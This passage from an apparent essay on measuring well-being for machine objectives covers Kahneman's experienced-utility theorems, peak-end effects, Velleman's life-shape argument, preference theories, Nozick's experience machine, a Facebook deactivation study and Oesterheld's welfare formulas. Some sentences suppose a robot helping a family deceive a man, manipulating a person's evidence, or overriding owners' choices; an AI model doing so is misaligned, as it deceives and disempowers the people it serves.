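Theorem 1 requires only that the raw ratings put moments in the right order and identify the neutral point. The step from 2 to 3 need not be as large as the step from 6 to 7, because the function v corrects for uneven steps. Applying the theorem therefore requires finding v. One way is to ask how much time at one level is as bad as a given time at another. In an example from Mitrouchev (2023), *From Decision Utility to Experienced Utility*, if one minute at −5 is as bad as two minutes at −3, then v(−5) is twice v(−3). Skyrms and Narens (2019), in *Measuring the hedonimeter*, develop the same idea, using time where von Neumann and Morgenstern's theory uses probability.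 The resulting scale is stronger than von Neumann and Morgenstern's because it has a true zero, so ratios as well as differences are meaningful. But this method relies on a person to make trade-offs between intensity and time, and the colonoscopy patients hardly took time into account when they looked back.

Theorem 2 needs no v, but it requires that equal steps in the ratings stand for equal steps in feeling. Anyone who adds or averages ratings makes this assumption, and it can change decisions. Suppose a machine must choose between a sharp treatment (one minute at −8) and a dull one (two and a half minutes at −4). Multiplying each rating by its minutes gives −8 and −10, so the machine would choose the sharp treatment. But if pain rated −8 is four times as bad as pain rated −4, and v therefore squares the ratings while keeping the minus sign, the totals are −64 and −40, and the machine would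 choose the dull one. The ratings have the same order in both cases, so their order alone can't settle the choice.

Both theorems also assume that the scale keeps the same calibration throughout. Kahneman and colleagues concede that this probably fails across very different situations, such as someone's experiences as a baby and as an adult. Mitrouchev doubts that even the neutral point is stable, since a person who has become rich enough for caviar may no longer get much pleasure from tuna. Kahneman and colleagues would answer that what produces a neutral experience can change while the neutral experience stays the same. If you put one hand in each of two pails of warm water, one warmer than the other, both hands eventually feel neither hot nor cold. On this view, tuna now gives the person an experience that is lower on the same scale.

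Misplacing the zero of a well-being scale by one point does not affect a machine's comparison of two ways for the same person to spend the same month, because the error adds equally to both plain sums and cancels out. But when an action affects how long somebody lives, the error is added again for every extra day and does not cancel out.

### The cold-water trials as sums

For the 21 students who felt clear relief in the long trial, the average pain was 8.5 after 60 seconds and 4.4 after 90. To turn these two readings into totals, assume that the pain was 8.5 throughout the first minute, that it then fell in a straight line, and that equal steps on the scale are equal steps in pain. The totals are:

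Short trial: 8.5 × 60 = 510 pain-seconds

Long trial: 510 + (8.5 + 4.4)/2 × 30 = 510 + 193.5 ≈ 704 pain-seconds

| | Short trial | Long trial |
|---|---|---|
| Total pain (pain-seconds) | 510 | 704 |
| Average pain | 8.5 | 7.8 |
| Peak-end score | 8.5 | 6.45 |

The long trial contains about 38% more pain, but its peak-end score is lower. A machine that maximised ratings given afterwards would therefore pick the worse episode. So would a machine that minimised average pain during the trial, even with a perfect record of every moment, because the extra 30 seconds are milder than the rest. Padding the short trial with 30 neutral seconds makes the averages comparable and lowers the short trial's average to 5.7.

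The assumptions affect the size of the gap much more than its direction. The first minute was the same in both trials, so how pain varied during that minute does not affect the difference. If the pain in the last half-minute stayed between 4.4 and 8.5, it added between 132 and 255 pain-seconds. Even without equal steps, the axioms rule out that the long trial was better. By the first axiom, adding neutral time to the short trial leaves its total unchanged, and by the second, making those neutral seconds painful cannot raise the total.

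The peak-end score also stays the same however much longer the mild pain continues. Another hour at 4.4 would add 15,840 pain-seconds and leave the score at 6.45. People might well notice an extra hour of pain, but a machine that had learned the rule from short episodes could apply it to long ones.

These totals leave out how the student feels when he later remembers the experiment. Suppose the gentler ending makes him feel one point better whenever he remembers the experiment. A little over three minutes of remembering would then offset the extra 193.5 pain-seconds. The axioms allow these feelings to be counted, since pleasant and unpleasant memories are experiences too, but somebody would have to measure them.

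### Does the order of experiences matter?

According to a corollary of Theorem 1, total utility depends only on how much time a person spends at each level, so neither the order nor the date of the moments matters. This time neutrality removes propinquity from Bentham's list. Kahneman and colleagues defend the change by pointing out that people make decisions at a particular time, when near events seem more important than distant ones, whereas the total utility of an episode isn't tied to any such point in time. A neutral rule also avoids favouring acts that bring immediate benefits and long-term harms.

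Mitrouchev objects that people can have personal reasons to give some moments more weight than others. His example is a man who rates getting up for work at −2 and playing with his cat in the evening at 7, and who gives the evening more weight because he cares more about it. This example is not very persuasive, because the 7 already includes his greater enjoyment of the evening and extra weight would count it twice. Mitrouchev also discusses the philosopher Derek Parfit's example of someone who is indifferent to any pain that falls on a future Tuesday. Such a person would choose agony on Tuesday over mild pain on Wednesday. Parfit thought this irrational because the day of the week is no reason to care less, and he thought the same about caring less about pains more than a year away.

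The third axiom implies separability, so the contribution of one stretch of experience does not depend on what comes before or after it. The axiom applies to how an activity feels, not to the activity itself. Activities themselves clearly seem not to be separable, and Kahneman and colleagues accept this. A walk, for example, is more attractive after a morning at a computer than after a morning of tennis. If tennis has made the walk tiring, the walk's instant utility is lower, and the sum includes that lower value.

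Mitrouchev thinks that this reply does not go far enough. In his example, John rates a football match at 6 and the beer afterwards at 7, a total of 13. If he has the beer first, he rates it at 5 and the match at −3, a total of 2. Mitrouchev concludes that separability holds only for experiences far enough apart in time not to influence each other. But the axiom doesn't require the two afternoons to have equal totals, since they contain different feelings. The example is a bigger problem for planning, because a machine that had recorded 6 for football and 7 for beer, and then scheduled the beer first, would predict 13 and get 2. It can't plan with a fixed value for each activity, even though it can add up feelings after they have occurred.

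A deeper objection is that the order of moments may matter even when the feelings in them are held fixed. Velleman (1991), in *Well-Being and Time*, compares two lives. One begins with deprivation and setbacks and ends in success and a peaceful retirement. The other begins with a blissful childhood and early triumphs and ends in misery. Each moment in one life matches a moment of equal well-being in the other, so the sums are the same. Velleman thinks most people would still consider the improving life better. Dorsey (2015), in *The Significance of a Life's Shape*, uses the name "shape of a life hypothesis" for the idea that an upward slope makes a life better, and finds it plausible.

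Velleman thinks that later events change what earlier ones mean, not that late pleasures simply count for more. He imagines offering a politician ten successful years, either in his thirties or in his fifties. He suspects that the politician would not much care which, but would care if he learned that the early success led to a sudden decline and the late one was the culmination of a long struggle. Velleman also compares two people who each spend ten equally unhappy years in a marriage. One divorces and has a happy second marriage, while the other's first marriage grows into a happy one. Every day may feel as good in one case as in the other, but in the second the bad years led to the happy ones.

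Hedonists, who hold that only pleasure and pain matter for how well a life goes, can reply that readers don't really imagine equal sums. An improving life would normally contain hope and pride, and a declining one regret, and leaving these out takes effort. Velleman answers that people who prefer the improving life would explain their preference by the trend, not by any extra happiness in old age. This is weak evidence, because Velleman is guessing what people would say, and people often cannot say what drives their judgements.

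Daily Philosophy's *Happy Endings* suggests that readers may also be biased because they tend to think about the part of each life that corresponds to their own age. The person with the improving life is happier from the midpoint onwards, so a reader who thinks mainly about those years will overrate that life as a whole. The peak-end rule could also explain the preference, since people who judge an episode by its ending would prefer a life that ends well. These explanations make the preference less reliable as evidence against adding, though they don't prove it mistaken. They apply less well to the two marriages, which both end happily.

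Velleman also argues that adding has the odd consequence that a happy childhood would permanently raise the lowest value the whole life could have. Hedonists can accept this, because later misery doesn't undo fifteen happy years. Another work with the same title as Velleman's, *Well-Being and Time*, defends adding the good and subtracting the bad without giving any period of life less weight, and allows the story of a life to matter only where it affects experience. Velleman would disagree, because the marriages in his example differ in value even though the days feel the same. Axioms about sums can't settle this disagreement between hedonists and their critics, which is about whether anything besides experience can make a life better.

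Separability would simplify a machine's task, because the machine could rank possible futures without knowing the person's past, except where the past still affects how the person feels. If Velleman is right, the machine needs the person's biography, including the years before the machine was switched on. It would also have to judge which successes redeem which failures, and it can't learn that from ratings of how someone feels.

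### Finding an episode that stands alone

Read raises a difficulty even for people who accept the axioms. In his view, we can call one episode better than another only if the measurement is comprehensive and the episode leaves the rest of the person's life unchanged. He calls the second condition personal independence.

The colonoscopy studies may not even have been comprehensive. Patients rated their pain, but they may also have felt fear, hope or curiosity, which a pain rating need not include. Similarly, a guest asked at a party how happy they are may report how much they are enjoying the party and leave out their worry about a medical test. Personal independence is even harder to achieve. The pleasure of a party begins when the invitation arrives and continues in memory after the evening ends. An observer can measure over a longer period, but will always miss some effects unless the period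 is the whole life. Read says that he could not think of any episode that could be moved from one life to another without changing anything else, and that painful colonoscopies certainly do not qualify.

Kahneman and colleagues wrote that the set of outcomes to which their analysis applies is "certainly not empty". Read provisionally concludes that it may be empty or very small, except for whole lives measured with methods that nobody has yet.

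Read may be too pessimistic about comparisons between policies. As he notes, we need to know only how a person feels overall at a given moment, not how much of that feeling comes from the party. Researchers could randomly assign people to two versions of a service and record their feelings at sampled moments for a year. The difference between the totals would include any anticipation and memory that occurred within the year, so researchers would not need to isolate an episode. This method would still require a comprehensive measure of each moment and much patience from participants, and it would not help a machine that had to choose within seconds.

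### Kahneman's later view

Kahneman came to doubt that people want to maximise the sum of their experiences. In a 2005 paper with the economist Robert Sugden, quoted by Mitrouchev, he mentioned the possibility of seeing life as a growing stock of memories, more like a photograph album than a home movie. The life with the largest total of momentary happiness might not leave the best memories. Conversable Economist's *Daniel Kahneman people don't want to be happy* (2019) traces his later, blunter claim through a 2010 talk and a December 2018 podcast with the economist Tyler Cowen. UCLA Anderson Review's *The Unhappy Quest for a Happiness Index* quotes what he told Cowen: "They actually want to maximize their satisfaction with themselves and with their lives." In a 2018 interview with the Israeli newspaper *Haaretz*, he said he had helped develop tools for something he considered important but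 most people are not interested in.

Feeling good and being satisfied with one's life can be conflicting aims. According to Quartz's *Nobel Prize-winning psychologist says most people don’t really want to be happy*, Kahneman's research found that time with friends was very effective at making people feel good, yet people who pursue long-term goals for satisfaction do not necessarily make time for it. He also thought that satisfaction depends mostly on comparisons. A machine that maximised total utility might fill someone's week with time with friends, and the person might be dissatisfied because they had meant to finish a book.

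Kahneman's doubt is about what people want, so it conflicts most directly with Bentham's claim that pleasure and pain determine what people do. It does not show that satisfaction is better for people than pleasant experience, and the theorems still hold. But they only cover how to add experiences once someone has decided that the total matters, and Kahneman no longer thought most people would decide that for themselves.

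Mitrouchev goes further. He argues that if memory is what matters to people, a planner should perhaps give them the episode they remember as less bad, which is the longer one in the cold-water case. And since people choose by what they remember, he thinks economists may as well go back to measuring welfare by choices. He adds that there is little evidence of a real gap between experience and choice, citing a 2017 study by Akay and colleagues in which British households' preferences largely agreed with their reported well-being. But reports of well-being don't record experience moment by moment, and we would expect them to agree with choices if memory shaped both.

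## The preference-based objection: is experience all that counts?

Kahneman's later doubt was about what people want. Preference theories of welfare add that a person's life goes well to the extent that their preferences are satisfied, so someone who would rather finish a book than have a pleasant week is better off finishing it. Pleasure still counts, because nearly everybody wants it, but so does anything else that people want. If these theories are right, the first premise of the argument for reported well-being, that a machine should serve the quality of people's experience, is false.

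### Actual and informed preferences

The word "satisfied" is a little misleading here, since it suggests a feeling. *Two Ways to Satisfy (and No Way to Satisfy Utilitarians)* defines a preference as satisfied if and only if what the person prefers is the case. The person need not feel fulfilled or even know about it. If a woman wants her brother to survive a shipwreck, her preference is satisfied when he reaches the shore, even if she doesn't hear the news for days.

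This definition is very broad. Derek Parfit imagined meeting a stranger who has an apparently fatal disease and strongly wanting him to be cured. The stranger later recovers, but they never meet again and Parfit never hears of it. It is hard to believe that the recovery makes Parfit's own life go better. Preference theorists can reply that only preferences about a person's own life count towards their welfare, but it is difficult to say which preferences those are. Many parents, for example, would say that how their children fare is part of how their own lives go.

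Economists usually work with actual preferences, which people reveal in their choices and statements. Harsanyi, in *Utilities, Preferences, and Substantive Goods*, argues that welfare economics and ethics should instead use informed preferences, meaning those a person would have if they had all the relevant information and made full use of it. His example is Ron, who has pneumonia and asks for medicine B because he wrongly believes it works best. B would do nothing, but medicine A would cure him. Ron's informed preference is therefore for A, and Harsanyi thinks only this preference shows what is good for him.

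Nobody can observe an informed preference, so Harsanyi suggests two ways of inferring one. An observer can start from the person's own aims, such as Ron's wish to recover, or look at what knowledgeable people prefer and assume this person would prefer much the same. Harsanyi also excludes preferences he considers spurious, such as a compulsive hand-washer's wish to wash again, or a taste somebody has talked themselves into because it is fashionable.

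Once preferences have been filtered in this way, it may be unclear why they are still needed. The philosopher Tim Scanlon holds that friendship and knowledge are good for people in themselves, and that people want them because they recognise this. Harsanyi thinks the reverse, that these things are good for people because people want them. He argues that friendship would have no intrinsic value for solitary creatures who could not enjoy company, even if they understood how useful a friend might be. Both reject the view that only experience counts, so an argument against that view does not by itself establish a preference theory.

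### The experience machine and the deceived businessman

In 1974 the philosopher Robert Nozick imagined a machine that could give people any experiences they liked, such as writing a great novel or making a friend, while they floated in a tank with electrodes attached to their brains. Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine* quotes his version of 1989, in which the choice is for life and people forget having made it. Trustworthy beings from another galaxy offer the machine to everyone, so nobody has to stay outside to look after others. The argument then runs as follows:

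1. A life in the machine would contain more pleasure than an average life outside it.
2. If only experience made a life good for the person living it, that person would therefore be better off in the machine.
3. Most people, thinking only of their own good, would refuse to connect.
4. The best explanation for their refusal is that something besides experience, such as really writing the novel, also makes a life good for someone.

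Step 4 is an inference to the best explanation. It can't be a proof, because what most people value need not be valuable. Most people also care about wealth, but it doesn't follow that someone who doesn't care about it is mistaken.

Shelly Kagan gives an example that could happen in ordinary life. One businessman is happy because his family loves him and his colleagues respect him. Another has exactly the same experiences, but his family and colleagues are deceiving him for their own gain. If only experience counts, the two lives are equally good. Harsanyi thinks people want real love, success and respect rather than a "fool's paradise", even if they could not tell the difference. A household robot that served only the second man's felt well-being would have no reason to tell him the truth. If he were about to find out, it might even have a reason to help his family keep the secret.

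Harsanyi's main objection to what he calls happiness theory is that it rules out altruism. If people did everything for their own happiness, parents would make sacrifices for their children mainly to feel good themselves, which he finds absurd. He also points out that desires often come before the pleasure. Fans enjoy their team's victory because they already wanted the team to win. These are good objections to a theory about motives, such as Bentham's claim that pleasure and pain determine what people do. But a hedonist can agree that parents act for their children's sake and still deny that the sacrifice makes the parents' own lives better.

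Altruistic preferences also lead to double counting when we add up welfare across people. If a mother's wish for her son's happiness counts towards her welfare, his happiness enters the total once through him and again through her. The happiness of a child with many devoted relatives would then count for more than an orphan's.

### Testing the refusal

Hedonists mostly attack the fourth step by offering other explanations for the refusal. The most discussed is status quo bias, an irrational preference for leaving things as they are. In 2010 Felipe De Brigard reversed Nozick's question, telling students that they were already in a machine and asking whether they wanted to leave. He told some that in real life they were prisoners in a maximum-security prison, and others that they were millionaires in Monaco.

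De Brigard's version has the opposite bias, because the machine is the status quo. Weijers (2013), in *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!*, tried to remove status quo bias. His subjects advised a stranger called Boris, who had unknowingly spent half his life in a machine and half in reality. Nearly all of Boris's best experiences had occurred in the machine, and he now had to choose one or the other for good. Rowland (2017), in *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine*, gave subjects a similar story but made the two lives equally happy. Hindriks and Douven (2018), in *Nozick's experience machine*, replaced the machine with a pill that changes how people feel but leaves them in the real world.

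| What people had to choose | Number of people | Share choosing the machine or pill | Study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether to enter Nozick's machine | 79 | 16% | Weijers |
| Whether to leave the machine for a prison | 24 | 87% stayed | De Brigard |
| Whether to leave the machine for a life of luxury in Monaco | not given here | 50% stayed | De Brigard |
| The better life for Boris, with far more pleasure in the machine | 77 | 55% | Weijers |
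| The better life for Boris, with equal pleasure | 81 | 10% | Rowland |
| Whether to enter a briefly described machine | not given here | 29% | Hindriks and Douven |
| Whether to take an experience pill | not given here | 53% | Hindriks and Douven |

The prison result is the most dramatic, but it shows little about status quo bias, since someone who values reality may still prefer a pleasant illusion to a cell. The Monaco case is a better test because the life outside the machine is pleasant too. But leaving the machine would also mean losing everyone the person knows, and reluctance to do that isn't obviously irrational. Basil Smith raised this objection in 2011, and his experiments suggested that this reluctance accounts for part of the apparent bias.

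Weijers reports a comparison that better shows how much the status quo matters. In an earlier run of the Boris experiment, 60% of 124 people chose the machine when Boris had already divided his life between the machine and reality, and 48% of 93 did so when he had not. This 12-point difference is sizeable, but it narrowly misses the usual standard of significance even on the more lenient one-sided test. It is also much smaller than the gap between the 16% who chose the machine in Nozick's question and the 55% who chose it for Boris, so most of that gap must have other causes, such as choosing for a stranger.

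According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, about a third of those who chose reality in Weijers's test of Nozick's experience machine case gave reasons that the thought experiment rules out, such as that the machine might break down. In a 2018 study by Guido Löhr, 46% of the philosophers who chose reality misimagined the case in a similar way, compared with 39% of laypeople. De Brigard (2025), in *Reality Doesn't Matter*, suggests that risk aversion may also distort the answers.

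Rowland accepts the results but thinks that hedonists have misread them. Boris's machine offers vastly more pleasure than reality, so someone who values both pleasure and reality could sensibly recommend it. When Rowland held pleasure equal, 73 of 81 people recommended the real life. Seven of the other eight gave explanations suggesting that they had answered by mistake or believed the machine would be safer or more pleasant. The encyclopedia article argues that Rowland undermined the study by not letting people answer that the two lives were equally good. That judgment is too harsh, because Rowland also asked people to explain their choice, and only one of the 73 said that it made no difference.

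A subtler difficulty is the freebie problem. When two lives are equally pleasant, choosing the real one sacrifices no pleasure, so even someone who is 95% sure that only pleasure matters has a reason to choose it. Rowland's 90% therefore shows that most people give reality some weight, but not how much. Weijers's result suggests that the weight is limited, since about half of his subjects gave up reality when the machine offered enough extra pleasure. Together, the two experiments fit the view that experience is one important good among several.

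Hedonists can accept that people value reality and still try to debunk this preference by explaining it in a way that gives no reason to think it correct. Matthew Silverstein argued in 2000 that a desire for pleasure shapes all our other desires, including those that seem to oppose it. On his account, people learn to care about reality because doing so usually brings them pleasure, and they continue to care about it in imaginary cases where it doesn't. Harsanyi unintentionally supports this explanation when he observes that basing one's life on false beliefs is dangerous. But a similar argument would also debunk the desire for pleasure. People may have come to care about pleasure because pleasant things helped their ancestors survive, and hedonists don't regard that as a reason to doubt that pleasure is good.

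The experience machine also poses a problem for preference theories. The 16% who would enter it apparently want to, and if that preference survives full information, these theories imply that the machine is the best place for them. Anyone who thinks a life in the tank would be bad even for those people needs a view more like Scanlon's.

### Choosing against one's own forecast

In *What Do You Think Would Make You Happier? What Do You Think You Would Choose?* (2012), Daniel Benjamin, Ori Heffetz, Miles Kimball and Alex Rees-Jones studied more familiar choices than Nozick's. They gave about 2,700 Americans hypothetical scenarios and asked which option would make them happier or more satisfied, and which they thought they would choose. In one scenario, the first job paid $80,000 and left time for seven and a half hours of sleep. The second paid $140,000, but its unusual hours allowed only about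 six.

The two answers agreed 83% of the time. The differences were systematic, and people's choices were partly explained by whether they expected an option to give them a sense of purpose, control over their lives, a happier family or higher status. When the answers differed, people chose an option that they themselves expected to make them less happy, so these were not errors of prediction.

Hypothetical choices have no consequences, so in 2014 the same four economists published a study of a real one. They surveyed 561 American medical students who had just submitted their rankings of hospital residencies, the training posts that follow medical school. The students repeated their rankings, said how happy and satisfied they expected to be in each post, and rated features such as its prestige. Their rankings implied substantially different trade-offs between these features than their expected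 well-being did. Expected life satisfaction matched their choices more closely than expected happiness did, even when the researchers included happiness in later years.

A hedonist will say that the 83% makes expected happiness a very good predictor of choice, and that in the remaining cases people pursue things that are not good for them. A student may, for example, choose a prestigious hospital out of vanity, or because her parents expect it. A preference theorist will answer that people have many aims, and that a choice isn't a mistake just because it gives up some happiness for a sense of purpose. The studies can't show which reading is right, but they do refute the old argument from economists that people always choose whatever they expect to be most pleasant.

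People choose to stay on Facebook even though leaving it improves their well-being. In *The Welfare Effects of Social Media*, Hunt Allcott, Luca Braghieri, Sarah Eichmeyer and Matthew Gentzkow (2020) asked American users how much they would need to be paid to deactivate their accounts for four weeks before the 2018 midterm elections. The median answer was about $100. From the roughly 1,660 people who would accept less than $102, the researchers randomly chose some and paid them to deactivate.

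Those who left Facebook gained about an hour a day, and spent more time with friends and family and more watching television alone. They followed the news less closely and became less polarised in their political views. Their reported well-being rose by 0.09 standard deviations on an index that included happiness, life satisfaction, depression and anxiety. This is a small improvement, perhaps a quarter to two-fifths of the effect of self-help psychological therapies. Researchers also texted participants during the four weeks to ask how they felt. These answers, which are closer to experienced utility, improved too, but not by a statistically significant amount.

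On the hedonist reading, people demanded $100 to give up Facebook even though it was making them slightly worse off. Habit or status quo bias could explain this, since people tend to ask more to give up what they have than they would pay to get it. After the experiment, the people who had deactivated their accounts used Facebook less than the others, which suggests that many had learned something about themselves.

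But people who had just spent a month without Facebook still valued it. To stay off for another four weeks, they demanded at most about 14% less than people who had not left. Preference theorists can argue that this preference was informed, because these people knew what leaving felt like and most still wanted a substantial sum to do it again. They may have wanted to keep up with distant friends and the news even if doing so slightly lowered their mood. Hedonists are also limited in what they can conclude, because the well-being experiment did not include the people who valued Facebook most.

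A machine that maximised the well-being index would therefore keep users like these off Facebook, while one that relied on their asking price would let them stay on. More data about how the users felt would not settle which objective is right.

### When preferences are the problem

Preference theories need informed preferences because actual ones can be mistaken, but more information does not solve every problem with them. It would solve Ron's, because he wants to recover from pneumonia and has merely picked the wrong medicine. A machine that knew which medicine treats pneumonia could work out what he would prefer if he were informed.

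Addicts are a harder case because most of them already know the relevant facts. Harsanyi proposes to go by the person's own considered judgement. If an addict decides after careful reflection that he would be better off without the drug, and seeks treatment to show he means it, that is his informed preference, whatever he does when the next craving comes. If he reflects just as carefully and decides to continue, Harsanyi accepts that too. An informed preference can also involve accepting pain. During his last illness, Sigmund Freud refused strong painkillers because he would rather think clearly in torment than be unable to think clearly. Harsanyi respects this as Freud's own view of his interests. A hedonist has to say that Freud made his last months worse for himself, unless clear thinking gave him enough pleasure to outweigh the pain.

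The third problem is that people may stop wanting what they cannot have. In *Sour Grapes* (1983), the philosopher Jon Elster called the results adaptive preferences. The book's title refers to the fable of a fox who cannot reach some grapes and decides that they are sour. Elster distinguished this from deliberately training oneself to want less, as a Stoic might. The fox changes his mind unintentionally, and only because the grapes are out of reach. If his new preference counted as satisfied, taking the grapes away would do him no harm.

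Amartya Sen applied the point to poverty. People who have been deprived for a long time, such as landless labourers or wives whose husbands dominate them, may learn to expect little and to take pleasure in small mercies. Sen cited a survey from near Calcutta in 1944, the year after the Bengal famine, in which 48.5% of widowers described their health as ill or indifferent, but only 2.5% of widows did. Widows were among the most deprived people in that society, and they are unlikely to have been so much healthier than the widowers.

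Information helps less here than it does with Ron. Elster's fox does not have to be wrong about any fact, and a widow may know exactly how other women live and still not want what she cannot have. Harsanyi's second method might detect the problem, since most well-informed people want good health and some independence. But an observer who uses it replaces the widow's preferences with other people's, and Harsanyi used preferences to avoid judging people's lives by somebody else's values.

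Hedonists cannot claim this objection as their own, because Sen also aimed it at happiness. Someone who has learned to be content with very little will report a high score, and a machine guided by these scores would direct its help elsewhere. The hedonist can reply that if deprived people really are content, they are to that extent less badly off, and that their hunger and early deaths still reduce total happiness. This reply answers part of the objection, but it doesn't address the case of a woman who is healthy, content and forbidden to leave the house, where critics would say that her contentment is part of the problem.

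### Preferences as evidence

The philosopher Daniel Hausman, partly in work with the economist Michael McPherson, treats preferences as evidence of welfare but denies that welfare consists in satisfying them. *Valuing Health* (Zameska 2019) describes this "evidential view", on which there is good reason to defer to people's judgement about their own lives when they have the relevant information and reason well. On a weaker version, outsiders are just unlikely to judge better. Ron's choice of medicine carries little weight on this view because he is misinformed. Parfit's stranger is no problem for it either, since a wish for a stranger's recovery isn't evidence about the wisher's own welfare.

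The evidence may still be hard to interpret. Schönhuber (2020), in *A Defence of Health-Related Quality of Life Measurement Against Hausman's (2015) Critique*, illustrates one of Hausman's worries with a person who loves playing the piano and wrongly thinks a certain illness would make it impossible. She will say the illness would be terrible, but her answer combines what she cares about with a false belief, and an observer who has only the answer can't separate the two. Hausman concludes that it would be better to look directly at the goals behind such judgements. Schönhuber replies that a biased judgement can still indicate well-being, and that a measure that tried to record everybody's goals would be too cumbersome to use.

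On Hausman's evidential view, the Facebook experiment involves two imperfect indicators that disagree. A researcher would then ask which is more reliable for this kind of decision, and might trust the well-being index more where habits are strong and the asking price more where people are pursuing long-term projects. This approach is sensible for research but less useful for writing an objective function, because the view includes no account of what quantity the two indicators are evidence of.

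### Who gets to decide

Many people also object to a well-being machine because it would override their choices for their own good. Harsanyi distinguishes two kinds of paternalism: coercing people to prevent them from harming themselves, and refusing to help them do it. He thinks coercion is justified only if the damage would be utterly intolerable or would seriously hurt innocent bystanders, but refusing to help is generally permissible. For example, one need not buy an alcoholic another drink, but one has no right to forcibly stop him from drinking.

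The distinction between refusing to help someone and stopping him is less clear for machines. A household robot that declines to fetch whisky for someone who can walk to the shop has only refused to help. But if its owner cannot get out of bed and depends on it for everything, the same refusal prevents him from drinking.

The objection does not depend on a preference theory of welfare. A hedonist can hold that only experience makes lives go well and still think that people have a right to make themselves miserable. Kahneman and colleagues thought that people often choose badly, but gave independent reasons for leaving them free. A machine, however, has that restraint only if its designers build it in. Maximising one score gives no weight to a right to choose, except where interference would make people unhappy enough to lower the score.

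Switching to informed preferences would not solve the problem. Harsanyi concedes in a note that observers have to define another person's informed preferences by the best information they themselves have, which may contain errors. He also concedes that people who apply the test to themselves will always find that their informed preferences match their actual ones. A machine could therefore overrule Ron in the name of what he really wants, even if it was wrong about the pneumonia, and Ron could not refute it from his own point of view.

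Some defenders of preference-based policy argue that using people's preferences respects them as persons, even where the preferences are poor evidence of their welfare. Zameska answers that respect requires deferring only to autonomous preferences, and doubts that people's preferences about illnesses they have never had are autonomous, because people are bad at imagining such illnesses. The argument is stronger against surveys of hypothetical illnesses than against the wishes of someone who has lived with a condition for years.

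### Two formulas

Trying to write both experience and preferences as objective functions makes the dispute between them more precise. *Formalizing Preference Utilitarianism in Physical World Models* (Oesterheld, 2015) does this for preferences in cellular automata, simple model worlds made of cells that change state step by step according to a fixed rule. Oesterheld chose such worlds because nothing in them is labelled as a person, so a formula for welfare has to identify both the agents and their preferences from the physical pattern.

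Oesterheld starts from what one might do with a very strange organism: put it in various environments and see what it tends to bring about. He turns this into a calculation with Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising probabilities in the light of evidence. Let a be a structure in the world at time i, and let u be a possible utility function, which assigns a number to each complete history of the world. Then:

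P(u | a) = P(a | u) · P(u) / P(a)

P(a | u) is the probability that an approximately rational chooser who wanted to maximise u would have picked this structure. P(u) is the prior plausibility of u, which is higher for simpler functions. Suppose a small moving pattern either seeks light, with a prior of 0.1, or has no goals, with a prior of 0.9. Someone who wanted a light-seeker would pick this pattern one time in 100, and someone with no goal in mind would pick it one time in 10,000. The probability that it seeks light is then 0.001 / (0.001 + 0.00009), or about 92%.

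The welfare of the structure in the actual history h is the average of all possible utility functions, weighted by these probabilities:

U<sub>a</sub> = Σ<sub>u</sub> P(u | a) · u(h)

Total welfare is the sum of this over every structure at every moment. Most structures, such as a stretch of empty cells, should have no preferences and so add nothing to the total.

Oesterheld, in *Towards a Formalization of Hedonic Well-being in Physicalist World Models*, later changed one term to get a hedonistic version. It replaces u(h), how well the world really satisfies the agent, with the value one would expect given only the information stored in the agent's own physical state:

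H<sub>a</sub> = Σ<sub>u</sub> P(u | a) · E[u(h) | a]

On this formula, happiness is believing that one's preferences are fulfilled. Oesterheld's example is Anna, who wants above all to preserve the environment and has learned about it by reading, travelling and talking to experts. If what she has learned suggests that the environment is in a bad state, she is unhappy under the formula, even if the environment is doing better than she thinks.

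We can use the deceived businessman to express the difference in numbers. Suppose he wants only for his family to love him, which scores 1 if they do and 0 if they don't. Suppose also that everything he remembers makes it 95% likely that they do.

| | U (preferences fulfilled) | H (preferences believed fulfilled) |
|---|---|---|
| His family loves him | 1 | 0.95 |
| His family deceives him | 0 | 0.95 |

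To maximise U, a machine would have to change the family, or perhaps the man's wishes if it could, but to maximise H it could instead change the evidence he has.

Oesterheld acknowledges that the preference formula is incomputable, needs complete information about the world, does not solve how to compare different agents' utilities, and might let swarms of trivial agents with trivial preferences dominate the total. He says the hedonistic formula has these problems and others. One arises because a brain can contain information that its owner never uses. In his example, Bob knows accident statistics that put his risk of dying in a car crash next year at 0.01%, but he considers himself a better driver than most and believes the risk is 0.0001%. The formula uses the statistics, so it underestimates his happiness. It also gives an old belief as much weight as a new one, although winning the lottery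 is much more exciting in the first week than years later.

Bentham might not have recognised H as a measure of pleasure. Hedonists usually use "pleasure" to mean the raw feeling, and a warm bath can be pleasant without confirming any belief about one's goals. If Berridge is right that people can want things they no longer enjoy, an addict who has just obtained his drug could score well on H while feeling very little pleasure. Experienced utility therefore differs from both U and H.

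Questionnaire answers don't cleanly measure any of the three. When the businessman says how satisfied he is with his family life, he can only go by what he believes, so his answer reflects H more than U. When he says how cheerful he has been, he is closer to reporting Bentham's pleasures. A preference theorist who wanted to use surveys would have to check the answers against the facts, and a Benthamite would have to choose questions that ask about feeling.

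## What health surveys measure, and the Benthamite objection to them

Cloos wanted his second Utilibot to learn its owner's experienced utility from the RAND 36-item health survey. Researchers designed that survey, and the shorter EQ-5D that many health authorities prefer, to describe people's health and compare treatments, not to measure pleasure. What a machine would increase by maximising such a score depends as much on how the answers are turned into a number as on the questions.

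### The questions

The EQ-5D has five questions, one each on mobility, self-care, usual activities, pain or discomfort, and anxiety or depression. NICE, which advises the National Health Service in England on which treatments to fund, has published the wording of the pain question. Respondents tick the box that "best describes your health TODAY", choosing from no, slight, moderate, severe or extreme pain or discomfort. This wording is from the current version, the EQ-5D-5L, which has five answers to each question, compared with three in the older EQ-5D-3L.

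Researchers write the answers as a row of digits, with 1 for no problems. In the five-level version, 11231 stands for someone who walks and washes without difficulty, has slight problems with usual activities, is in moderate pain, and is not anxious or depressed. There are 5⁵ = 3,125 possible patterns, compared with 3⁵ = 243 in the older three-level version.

The SF-36 is longer. One of its 36 questions is about change over the past year, and the other 35 form eight scales. The RAND survey uses the same questions with slightly different scoring.

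| Scale | Questions | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| Physical functioning | 10 | Sport, stairs, carrying shopping, bathing |
| Physical role limits | 4 | Work left undone because of physical health |
| Emotional role limits | 3 | Work left undone because of emotional problems |
| Social functioning | 2 | Interference with seeing family and friends |
| Bodily pain | 2 | Severity, and interference with work |
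| Vitality | 4 | Energy and tiredness |
| Mental health | 5 | Nervousness, low mood, calm, happiness |
| General health | 5 | The person's own view of their health |

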